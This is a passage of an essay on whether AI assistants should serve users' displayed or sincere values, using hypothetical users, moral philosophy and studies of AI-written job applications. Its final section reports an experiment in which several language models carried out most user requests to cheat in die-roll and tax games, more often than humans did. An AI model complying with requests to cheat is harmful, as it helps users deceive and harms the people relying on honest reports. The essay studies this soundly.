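Engler and colleagues estimated how much sustainability and fees affected people's choices, then divided the sustainability estimate by the fee estimate. In the first German group, this gave 1.75/0.30 = 5.83, meaning that these investors would, on average, accept fees 5.83 percentage points higher for a more sustainable fund.

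| Group | Extra fee accepted, real money (points) | Extra fee accepted, hypothetical (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.83 | 5.06 |
| Germany, with the option of a bank account | 5.51 | 3.97 |
| France | 4.68 | 3.90 |

In all three groups, stated willingness to pay was lower when the choice was hypothetical than when it was real, the opposite of what overstatement would produce. The difference was statistically clear only for the Germans who could choose a bank account. Participants with a stronger tendency to give socially desirable answers did not consistently overstate their willingness to pay either.

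This result should make us wary of assuming that savers always exaggerate, but the stakes were very small. The ten winners came from a larger pool of 3,545 people. A fee of five percentage points on €500 is €25, but because so few participants were paid, the fee cost each one about 7 cents on average. Engler and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive may have been too weak to affect behaviour. If so, both groups may have overstated what they would pay by a similar amount.

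The estimated fees are also suspiciously large. Few savers would knowingly give up five per cent of their pension in a single year to make it greener. Participants with little financial knowledge didn't react to fees at all, and the more people ignore fees, the smaller the divisor and the larger the estimate.

### Asking in a way that people can answer

Maya's assistant could avoid some of these problems by treating "no preference" as an unanswered question. Very few of the German clients rejected sustainable products, so an assistant that recorded silence as opposition would nearly always be wrong. Counting silence as consent and moving her savings into a green fund would be just as wrong.

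It could also tell her how it will use her answer, for example by saying, "If you say yes, I'll put greener funds first, but you'll still see the others." She would then have no strategic reason to stay silent. She should also be able to give a partial answer, such as wanting a quarter of her pension in greener funds. Plain language would probably help too, because one of the German clients might have had a firm opinion on coal but none on Taxonomy alignment. Neither bank study tested plain language.

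The mystery shoppers' experience suggests that an assistant should store the client's own words alongside any category the software assigns. If Maya says she doesn't want to own oil companies and the assistant records this as "prefers ESG funds", a later recommendation could match the record and still include oil shares. She could catch the mistake if the assistant showed her both versions before recommending anything.

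None of these studies involved an AI, so we don't know whether assistants misrecord preferences as often as the German advisers did. Researchers could find out in much the same way, by giving testers scripted preferences, having them ask an assistant for help with a pension, and comparing the script with what the assistant saved.

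## Which of the user's values the assistant should serve

Maya has said that sustainability matters to her. Even if her assistant knew that she would not pay a cent more for a green fund in private, it would still have to decide which value to serve. It could choose her pension fund by the value that guides her when she is alone, which may be a comfortable retirement, or by the value she has displayed, sustainability.

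### The argument for the sincere value

It can seem obvious that the assistant should ignore the display. The reasoning has three premises:

1. An assistant should advance what its user would endorse on reflection, meaning after informed and unhurried thought.
2. The user wants to display a value only as a means to other people's approval.
3. When a means conflicts with an end, the means should give way.

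Hardly anyone will know which pension fund Maya chooses, so choosing a green one would win her little approval, and its higher fee would leave her less to live on. The assistant should therefore recommend the cheaper fund.

The idea that we should help people get what they would want on reflection comes partly from the economist John Harsanyi. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs or a passing emotion, so he thought we should go by the true ones. But he also insisted that the person's own wants must be the final standard. On this view, an assistant may correct Maya's belief that a fund reduces emissions, but may not decide for her whether to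 care about emissions.

The philosopher Peter Railton made the correction more exact in a 1986 essay, reprinted in Railton (2003), *Facts, Values, and Norms*. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with flawless reasoning and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, which is clear fluids. The definition refers to Lonnie's position because complete knowledge can change what a person needs. For example, a Maya who knew everything about pensions would have no use for a guide to fund fees, but she would want the actual Maya to read one.

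The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about the desires people have about their own desires. Frankfurt (2005) points out that we can notice what we feel, approve or disapprove of it, and want to be different. An addict may crave a drug and wish that he didn't. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's earlier remark that such an addict can meaningfully call his craving "a force other than his own".

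*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the addict to argue that a person's preferences are not enough to define her values, if preferences are just whatever produces her choices. Another example is a game in which children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An assistant that relied on their pointing would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

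But Harsanyi, Railton and Frankfurt support serving what a person would endorse, which may not be her sincere value. A sincere value guides her choices when nobody is watching, whether or not she approves of it. For example, a man who always puts money first in private may wish he cared about it less. Maya might, on reflection, wish she cared enough about the climate to pay for it. The argument supports the cheaper fund only if she approves of the value that guides her in private, and her bank records can't show whether she does.

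Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* also questions whether a person's idealised self has any special authority over her. It argues that we can't forever aim to approximate our idealised selves, and have to create ourselves actively. Maya might endorse one view after a month of reading about floods and another after a month of reading about pensioners who ran out of money, even if she was informed and unhurried both times. If her assistant chose what she read, it would partly be choosing the value it was supposed to discover.

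### The authority of instructions

Suppose a client tells her accountant to send $1,000 to a donkey sanctuary. Even if he is sure, perhaps rightly, that she would get more out of a holiday, he should send the money because it is hers. Her authority over the money doesn't depend on whether her choice makes her better off. The same reasoning applies to Maya's pension if she tells her assistant to consider only funds without oil companies.

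Railton suggests a different reason to defer to people: they ordinarily judge their own interests better than others do, because they learn from results. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to try 7-Up and feels better. After several more trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. But Railton warns that such learning is unreliable, and that someone can live out a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests. Maya will retire only once, so an assistant may well judge some of her financial interests better than she does. The case for obeying her therefore has to rest mainly on the pension being hers.

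Someone who favours serving the user's sincere values could reply that people would, on reflection, want assistants to follow their instructions. That is probably true, but if so, what a user would want on reflection will rarely justify overruling her.

Remarks have less authority than instructions. "Sustainability matters to me" doesn't tell the assistant to do anything, particularly if Maya wrote it while polishing a post for her colleagues. She would have more reason to complain if the assistant ignored a rule she typed into its settings than if it didn't apply this remark to her savings.

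### Wanting a good reputation for its own sake

People sometimes want approval for its own sake. Someone may spend years trying to clear a dead parent's name, although the parent can gain nothing from it. A teacher may want his pupils to think he is fair even if their opinion will never affect his career. If a good reputation can be an end in itself, an assistant has no general reason to rank it below the user's other ends.

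Beth, one of the three savers considered earlier, values a green fund at $60 for itself and another $60 for being seen to choose it. If the fund costs $100 extra and her colleagues will see her choice, she gains $20 by her own valuation. An assistant that counted only her sincere concern for the climate would calculate a $40 loss and advise her against it.

On reflection, Beth might not endorse her wish to be admired. Some people are embarrassed by how much they care about what others think and would rather care less, while others see nothing wrong with it. An assistant can't dismiss the second $60 without knowing which kind of person Beth is.

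This matters little for Maya's pension, because few people will see it. It matters more for the climate post, where she may mostly want her colleagues' approval.

### Acting on a hidden inference

Even if an end should always come before a means, the assistant may be wrong about the end. Suppose that Maya has told it to consider only green funds, and it thinks there is a probability *q* that she doesn't really care. If she doesn't, an ordinary fund would save her $100 a year. If she does, putting her in that fund would leave her, on balance, as badly off as losing $300. In either case she would mind being overruled, as much as losing *d* dollars. Ignoring her instruction is better for her only if

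100*q* > 300(1 − *q*) + *d*.

The assistant would need to be more than 75% sure if she didn't mind being overruled at all, and more than 87.5% sure if she minded as much as losing $50. If she minded as much as losing $100 or more, no amount of evidence would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how respect for someone's decisions can outweigh even certainty about their motives. The assistant could also ask whether she still wants to pay the extra fee, which would take her a few seconds to answer.

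Inferring a user's sincere values can itself be a problem. Samir, another hypothetical user, prays every day but lets his colleagues think he isn't religious, because they mock people who are. He has linked his calendar and bank account to his assistant, which could infer his religion from a short midday break and donations to a mosque. He asks it to suggest restaurants for a team lunch while sharing his screen. If it replies that it chose halal restaurants because of his faith, it serves his sincere value but reveals his religion to the colleagues he was hiding it from.

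He could reasonably object even if nobody else saw the reply. He linked his accounts for help with his schedule and his bills, and he never chose to tell the assistant about his religion. An assistant that refuses to store religious beliefs, as Claude does by default, remembers less but may still make the same inference again from the same calendar. A written note that a user's professed value is only for show would also be a privacy risk, since a partner or an employer might read it. If the assistant acted on the note without mentioning it, the user would find it hard to dispute.

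Ignoring such evidence completely could also harm Samir, for example if the assistant booked a restaurant that served almost nothing but pork. A sensible compromise is to act on a sensitive inference only in ways that would suit any user. The assistant could ask whether anyone in the group has dietary requirements, or include a few restaurants with a wide choice of dishes, without giving a reason. Samir would then have somewhere to eat without his colleagues learning anything about him.

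### The argument for the displayed value

These objections may suggest that the assistant should simply take people at their word. That argument also has three premises:

1. An assistant should go by what its user has told it about her values.
2. She has told it about her displayed value, while her sincere value, if different, is only a guess.
3. When her word conflicts with a guess, her word should win.

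An assistant that followed this rule would recommend a green fund to Maya. She could predict its behaviour and change it by saying something else, and it wouldn't need to study her spending for signs of hypocrisy.

People sometimes display values they don't hold because they are under pressure, and they aren't asking anyone to act on those values. Suppose Samir's employer can read his chats, and he tells the assistant on his work account that he isn't religious. If the assistant believed him and he also used it at home, it might plan a work trip over a religious festival he observes.

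A rule that the assistant should trust only free displays would be hard to apply, because pressure comes in degrees. Maya's colleagues don't threaten her, but she might feel awkward if she were the only one who never mentioned the climate. To decide whether her remark was free enough to count, the assistant would have to guess what she would have said without her colleagues, which is the kind of guess it was supposed to avoid.

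Pressure also doesn't make a display worthless to the person. Samir wants his colleagues to keep thinking that he isn't religious, and an assistant that ignored his display because he made it under pressure could seriously harm him. The assistant should avoid contradicting the display in front of his colleagues, but it shouldn't use the display as a guide to the rest of his life.

Maya may also have written her remark only for her colleagues. The assistant can take her at her word without treating everything she has written as addressed to it.

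### Displays that people grow into

Some people display a value because they are trying to acquire it. Their displays are harder to classify as true or false than the ones discussed so far. For example, Tom told his friends in January that he had become a vegetarian. He uses an assistant to plan his meals and order his food. Late one evening in March, alone at home, he asks it to order a bacon cheeseburger.

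If a value is sincere only when it guides unseen choices, Tom's burger seems to be evidence that his vegetarianism is insincere, but weak evidence if he has also eaten sixty vegetarian dinners alone since January. He may wish he didn't want meat, as Frankfurt's addict wishes he didn't want the drug.

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for coming to care about something one doesn't yet fully care about. An aspirant is still acquiring the new value and can't act entirely from it, so she may need other motives too, such as wanting a teacher's approval. On this view, Tom's wish to look consistent to his friends may be part of how he becomes a vegetarian. An assistant that dismissed his announcement as mere display could take away support he was relying on.

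The political theorist Jon Elster described a related effect in public debate, which he called the civilising force of hypocrisy. Speakers who want something for selfish reasons have to defend it to an audience as good for everyone, and they may have to ask for less to be believed. This can improve what people do without making them less selfish or giving them a new sincere value. Similarly, if Tom often eats with his friends, he may eat less meat because of them, even if he never comes to care about animals.

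Some evidence suggests that people's actions change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and value the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, as they might be for somebody who has just started to think about animals. People also tend to persist with things they have already invested in, even when they would do better to stop.

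But announcing a value differs from choosing or investing. Tom's announcement might commit him to changing his diet, or it might win his friends' admiration straight away and leave him with less reason to change. To find out, researchers could ask a random half of a group of new vegetarians to tell their friends and the other half to keep quiet for a year, then compare what the two groups bought.

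In the meantime, the assistant can order the burger without a lecture and keep suggesting vegetarian recipes. It should act differently if Tom had told it in January to refuse any order for meat after 9 p.m. He would then have given two conflicting instructions, and he made the earlier one because he expected the later one. The assistant could remind him of the rule and let him cancel it, perhaps with the change taking effect the next day. If he cancelled it every week, that would be better evidence that he had changed his mind than a single burger.

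An assistant that helps people grow into values also influences which values they acquire. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should regulate this influence so that people's preferences develop without manipulation and in ways they endorse on reflection. Endorsement alone would be a weak safeguard, because the influence can also produce the endorsement. If an assistant praised Tom's vegetarian dinners every day for a year, he might be glad of how he had changed, and another man might be equally glad after a year of praise for eating steak.

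### A mind that assigns itself values

A person can also hold a value because they want approval, without knowing that this is the reason. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a deliberately simple model of a mind with two parts. The unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act, but it can rewrite the conscious part's goals and reward or punish it with pleasure and pain. The conscious part controls what the person does and says, and is normally unaware of all this.

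In Dai's example, a man becomes obsessed with number theory because it is a route to status for him. He says he loves it for its own sake, and he is being honest, because the part of him that speaks is unaware of the status motive. Later he decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. This feels to him like an insight, but he changed his mind because the unconscious part of him found a better route to status. The model would also explain why some people sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and then lose interest in altruism once their power is secure.

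Maya might have started to care about the climate in the same way, soon after joining an office where people admired green living. Suppose she now pays extra for a green fund and tells nobody. Her concern is sincere, because it guides choices nobody sees, but she has it only because her colleagues would approve. Dai asks whose preferences we should count in a mind like this, and considers three answers.

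If we treat the person as a single agent, the unconscious goals are the real ones, and Maya's concern for the climate is just a means to status. Her assistant should then help her drop it as soon as her colleagues lose interest. But the conscious part may be the only part that has experiences, and so perhaps the only part that matters morally. It also makes the day-to-day decisions and could act against the unconscious part's goals before they changed again.

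We could instead count only the conscious part. This fits how most people think of themselves, but the conscious part's goals aren't stable. The mathematician would have given a different answer a year earlier, and it seems wrong to Dai for so much to depend on when we ask. One reader replied that people want many things for partly random reasons and still endorse them on reflection. For example, someone who met her husband because she missed a train doesn't love him any less for it.

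The last possibility is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson but admits not understanding the reasons for it. It is unclear how much weight each part should get, or who would decide. Another reader proposed that the unconscious goals should count as much as the conscious part wants, but this lets the conscious part decide everything.

The model is a thought experiment, and readers questioned whether minds work this way. One argued that status can't explain why so many talented people study mathematics. The same reader pointed out that if the unconscious part could turn off pain whenever that served its goals, torture wouldn't hurt.

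Still, under this model the argument for the sincere value has a weakness. If a display should give way because it is only a means to approval, and unconscious goals count as real ends, then Maya's sincere concern for the climate should give way too. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of sincere values has to side with the conscious part of the mind and accept that a value can deserve respect even if it began as a way to impress people.

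### Judging which value is really hers

Anyone who judges which of a user's values is the real one may be influenced by their own values. *The True Self* (The Dish, 2011) reports the philosopher Joshua Knobe's discussion of Mark Pierpont, who was attracted to men but had devoted himself to the "ex-gay" cause. Knobe suggested that people's views of who Pierpont really was would depend on whether they thought a gay life was good. The commentator Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own point of view, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, because both the desires and the repression came from him.

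Experiments support Knobe's suggestion. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes one of these studies, in which participants read about a man in conflict with himself. In one version he felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. In the other he wanted to sleep with men but concluded that it was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of his true self and the disapproving belief was not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite.

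People mostly chose whatever they agreed with as the true self. They would have chosen the considered belief in both versions if they had identified the true self with reflection, as Frankfurt's work might suggest, and rejected it in both if they had identified the true self with feeling.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two of the original three studies with 803 Americans, but not the third, the study of the man in conflict. The effect of moral goodness was smaller than in the original but still large. When participants had to choose between "true self", "surface self" and neither, the effect size was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 in the original. The effect of participants' own politics was much larger than in the original, at 0.35 compared with 0.04.

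The word "values" isn't neutral either. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe also describe an earlier study by Knobe and Erica Roedder, which used two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in discrimination but feels a pull towards equality. Although Jim acts against his considered belief in both stories, people tended to say that the first Jim didn't value discrimination and that the second did value equality.

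These participants were judging short stories, but people who label users' values for an AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose two of them read Maya's file, which shows warm remarks about the climate and a cheap fund with oil shares. An environmentalist might conclude that she cares deep down and that the fee put her off. Someone who thinks green investing is a fad might conclude that she is sensible deep down and that her colleagues have been pressuring her. Each would be attributing their own view to her. If most of a company's labellers shared the same politics, they would agree with one another, and the company might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

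Labellers could reduce the problem by recording what they can observe, such as "chose the cheaper fund, probably expecting nobody to see", without using the word "sincere". A company could also give them pairs of files that differ only in the value. One might describe a woman who praises green funds but buys oil shares, and the other a woman who praises faith-based funds but buys casino shares. If labellers called one woman's stated value sincere and the other's a pose, they would be judging the values rather than the women.

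Judgements about what a user would endorse on reflection are open to the same bias, perhaps more so, because nobody can observe the reflection. Asking the user doesn't fully solve this. Lee and Feldman note that people also tend to see their own true selves as good, so Maya may sincerely pick the more flattering answer.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI developers should stop treating people's preferences as the target. They accept that learning preferences is useful for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people know roughly how they would trade quality against cost. But over a whole life, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and they can't always say how much of one value they would give up for another. Their preferences also vary with the setting, change over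 time and depend on other people.

Serving the preferences a user would have if she were better informed solves only part of the problem. If Maya changes her mind because she learns that a fund doesn't reduce emissions, her new preference is better informed. But she might also stop caring about the climate between the ages of 30 and 50 without learning anything relevant. In that case, neither preference is more rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people can adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and such adaptation would be a poor reason to satisfy those preferences.

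They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet an ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants, and doesn't carry a preference from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It respects the user's values and lets them change, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help the user harm them.

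This proposal doesn't remove the conflict between Maya's values and her instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests and that the assistant should respect her autonomy, but they don't give a rule for when one outweighs the other. The ideal is still useful as a guide to how the assistant should behave while it remains unsure, as it nearly always will be. The earlier arguments are less helpful here because they depend on the assumption that the assistant has identified the value it should serve.

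The three users show how far apart those arguments can be.

| User | Serve the sincere value | Serve the displayed value | Treat the display as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, who praises green funds but wouldn't pay extra unseen | Recommend the cheaper fund | Recommend the green fund | Suggest moving a small part of her pension to a green fund |
| Samir, who hides his religion | Plan around his prayers, even if colleagues notice | Treat him as non-religious everywhere | Doesn't apply, as he isn't trying to lose his faith |
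| Tom, the vegetarian who orders a burger | Order it and suggest more meat, if the burger shows what he really values | Question the order | Order it and keep suggesting vegetarian recipes |

Samir needs the assistant to help with his religious life at home and keep quiet about it at work, so it would serve him poorly by acting on his sincere value openly or on his display in private. If Tom is really trying to become vegetarian, he is better off if the assistant treats his display as a step toward that. If he had only wanted to impress someone he was dating, and they had since broken up, more vegetarian recipes would just annoy him. The assistant could ask whether he still wants them, and he would have little reason to lie.

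A good assistant would ask Maya which pension fund she wants rather than treat a remark in her climate post as an instruction about her savings. It would first tell her that the greener fund costs, say, $100 more a year and explain whether that fund is likely to reduce emissions. If she chose the cheaper one, it would help her move her money there without reminding her of what she had written. It also shouldn't take one refusal as proof that her concern was fake. If she then asked for another enthusiastic post about green investing, the assistant would have to think about her colleagues as well.

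## When an assistant writes what others will judge

Suppose Maya has picked the cheaper pension fund and still wants an enthusiastic post about green investing. Some colleagues may move their savings after reading it. If a green fund costs each of them $100 more a year, it matters to them whether she is speaking from experience. A recruiter will rely on her job application in the same way, and if it gets Maya the job, another applicant doesn't get it.

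Maya wants to mention her office's energy review in the application. She analysed a year of electricity bills for the review, and a colleague ran the project. The office's electricity use later fell by 12%, but only because the firm gave up one of its floors.

### Four kinds of request

| What Maya asks for | In the application | In the post |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording of a true claim | "I analysed a year of electricity bills for our energy review", instead of "I did the energy spreadsheet" | "I'd like pension funds to own fewer oil companies", if that is what she thinks |
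| Selective emphasis | Opens with the review and omits that she turned down a place on the follow-up project | Describes what green funds refuse to own and omits their fees |
| A vague claim meant to mislead | "I worked on energy in a year when our office's use fell by 12%" | "Moving your pension is easier than you think" |
| A false claim | "I led our energy review" | "I moved my pension to a green fund last month" |

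Clearer wording helps the reader as well as Maya, since a recruiter can't tell much from "the energy spreadsheet". Her opinion about oil companies is also fair to publish. Someone can want funds to change without being willing to pay for it herself, and the sentence includes no claim that she has paid.

Whether selective emphasis misleads readers depends on what they expect. Recruiters know that applicants choose their best material, but colleagues who read a post urging them to move their savings might reasonably expect it to mention fees, so leaving out the fees is worse.

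Every word in the third row may be true, but Maya would be choosing those words because readers will draw a false conclusion. The line between this and selective emphasis isn't sharp, so the assistant could ask her how she would answer the obvious follow-up question, such as "What did you do to bring the 12% down?" If an honest answer would embarrass her, the sentence is probably misleading.

Maya could object that everyone exaggerates in applications. If recruiters assume that all applicants add a year to their experience, a candid applicant with four years gets credit for three. This is a fair reason to help her present true claims as strongly as possible. But each exaggeration also gives recruiters a reason to discount the next applicant's claims more heavily, and an assistant that writes for a large share of applicants would itself influence how much exaggeration recruiters expect.

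### Why effort can make a statement believable

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act that takes time, effort or money can be informative even if it is useless in itself, as long as it demands more from people who lack the quality observers are looking for. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this idea to job applications, which able workers find easier to write well.

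The same reasoning can apply to values. Suppose an employer asks for a detailed statement of what each applicant has done for the environment, and a convincing one earns a reward worth 3. Writing it costs a sincere applicant 1, because she only has to remember what she did. It costs an insincere applicant 5, because he has to invent a story and keep it straight in the interview. Their net gains from writing are

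3 − 1 = 2 for the sincere applicant and 3 − 5 = −2 for the insincere one.

Without an assistant, only sincere people write the statement, so the employer can believe it. If an assistant cuts both costs to 0.1, everyone gains 2.9 by writing the statement. Everyone therefore writes it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

The employer will eventually notice that everyone writes a statement. Suppose half of the applicants are sincere, and the employer would give 3 to an applicant it was sure was sincere and nothing to one it was sure was insincere. A statement is then worth only 1.5. The sincere applicant's net gain falls from 2 to 1.4, while the insincere applicant's rises from 0 to 1.4. Neither can safely stop writing statements, because the employer may treat silence as an admission of insincerity.

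Making the statement easier to write doesn't necessarily ruin it as a signal, though. It still separates the two groups as long as the reward outweighs the effort for sincere applicants but not for insincere ones. If an assistant polished true accounts but refused to make up experiences, the effort might fall to 0.1 for the sincere applicant and only to 4 for the insincere one. He still wouldn't write the statement, and she would save an evening's work. The signal can therefore survive help with the first kind of request, but not with the fourth.

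### What happened to cover letters

Galdin and Silbert tested whether AI had weakened written applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers send a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how closely proposals matched the job, giving marks for things like showing that the worker had read the details. The researchers set the marks for tailoring to zero if a worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application.

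Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even among those by the same worker. Among hired workers, those who had written more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully.

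By the spring of 2024, the average proposal was much more tailored, but the same difference in tailoring was worth only about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted success on the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time to write.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real market has probably not changed this much, because employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024.

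*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies 5.8 million applications on the same website over eight months around April 2023, when the site introduced the AI tool for workers on certain paid plans. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, as we would expect if the tool removed a difference in how much effort tailoring took. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%.

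Applicants who still wrote their own letters also got less credit for them, because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the website. This protects employers from polished but empty letters but makes things harder for newcomers. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which a fairly cheap intermediate test gives inexperienced applicants another chance to show what they can do.

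Cui and colleagues found no evidence that total hiring or job completion changed, although they warn that this may not hold in the long run. Workers who spent longer editing the AI's drafts were more likely to get an offer. The editing may have improved the letters, or the workers may have taken more trouble over jobs that suited them.

Other kinds of writing help seem to do less damage. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. It also cites a field experiment in which writing software that did not generate text raised jobseekers' hires and wages, and employers seemed no less satisfied. These results are consistent with clearer wording doing less damage than invented content, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

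All of these studies concern ability, not values. An employer soon learns whether a programmer can finish a job, but may never learn whether Maya cares about the climate. Statements about values could therefore become uninformative, and employers could take longer to notice than they did on Freelancer.com.

### Whether readers suspect AI

Ordinary readers may be slower to adjust than employers who read dozens of applications. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, who was either thanking them as a friend, applying to be a nanny or a data analyst, or giving feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told participants different things about how they were written. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. The scores below are standardised,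 so zero is roughly the average.

| What participants heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as people who heard that Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

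When the researchers raised the possibility that AI had written the email, impressions fell about a fifth of the way towards the bottom score. Zhu and Molnar infer that participants saw a 19% chance of this, and consider that too trusting. But the 46% is the share of people who had used AI at least once, not the share of messages that AI wrote, so 19% may have been a reasonable guess. The stronger evidence that participants were naive is that they made no allowance for AI until somebody mentioned it. The experiment took place in November 2024, and readers may have become more suspicious since.

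If Maya's colleagues are like these participants, they will read her post as her own words and think better of her for it. This makes a misleading post more effective and gives her little reason to admit she had help. Admitting it may hurt her less if the help was minor. Zhu and Molnar cite a study of apologies in which using AI hurt the writer's image less when it had only translated the text or corrected the grammar.

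Some people may also change to match what AI writes for them. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) showed 32 social media users designs for AI "clones" that would post, comment or reply for them. Participants liked the convenience but worried about authenticity. The paper reports that users tended to behave more like their clones to avoid awkward discrepancies. If an assistant wrote enthusiastic climate posts for Maya every week, she might feel she had to live up to them, as Tom did after announcing that he was a vegetarian. But most of the evidence comes from reactions to imagined products, and Maya might just as easily avoid the subject at lunch.

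### When software does the judging

Software will score Maya's application first. The AI assessment effect could already lead her to describe herself as more analytical, and the software may also affect how much of the application she writes herself.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people each wrote captions for 20 photographs. They earned a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. The researchers told a random half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the other half that a graduate student would.

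| | ChatGPT as judge | Human as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who wrote for a ChatGPT judge pasted text about twice as often as those who wrote for a human judge, which suggests that they used outside tools more, probably including AI. They may have felt that a person would disapprove or would be more worth impressing. Participants with a human judge did say that a high score would make them happier, regardless of what it paid.

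It is less clear whether the work got worse. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a human, while the graduate students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. Among captions of the same length, both preferred those written for a human. But people also changed the length of their captions depending on the judge, and graders liked longer captions, so an employer might not get worse work overall.

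Some applicants put on this kind of performance in automated interviews, where they typically record answers to fixed questions. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of these interviews and interviewed 17 people who had been through them. Nine had deliberately used certain keywords, and five had exaggerated their energy or expressions, for example by forcing a smile or keeping their eyes on the camera. Others had memorised answers. On Reddit, some people described having a chatbot write their answers and an AI voice read them out.

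These applicants were often guessing. Several didn't know whether the software scored their faces, or whether a person would ever watch the recording. One man simplified his answers because he thought the system couldn't handle nuance, so they would have revealed less about him even though he wasn't trying to deceive anyone. We can't tell how common this is, because the researchers chose forums where people exchange interview tips, and 17 people is a small sample.

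If employers told applicants what the software scores, applicants might put on less of a performance, though they could also use the information to tailor it more accurately. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites another approach, in which applicants choose between an AI and a human evaluator. Stronger and weaker applicants choose differently, so employers can learn something about applicants from their choice.

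### Whether people cheat more through a machine

Delegating a task to AI may also make dishonesty easier, because the user doesn't have to state the lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people see ten die rolls and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, which lets them cheat by reporting higher numbers.

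In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it's a 2, report a 6". Some chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from. Others set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
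| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| Through example data | 50% |
| Through the dial | 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures. People seem to cheat more when they can leave the details to the machine. The 15% figure may exaggerate this, because setting the dial even one notch away from the end marked for accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

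Maya would type her request, and typed instructions produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more often than the human. A button marked "make this more impressive" would be closer to the dial, because Maya could press it without deciding which facts to stretch.

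The larger difference was that the models obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second game, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% across the two games, even though they lost money by refusing.

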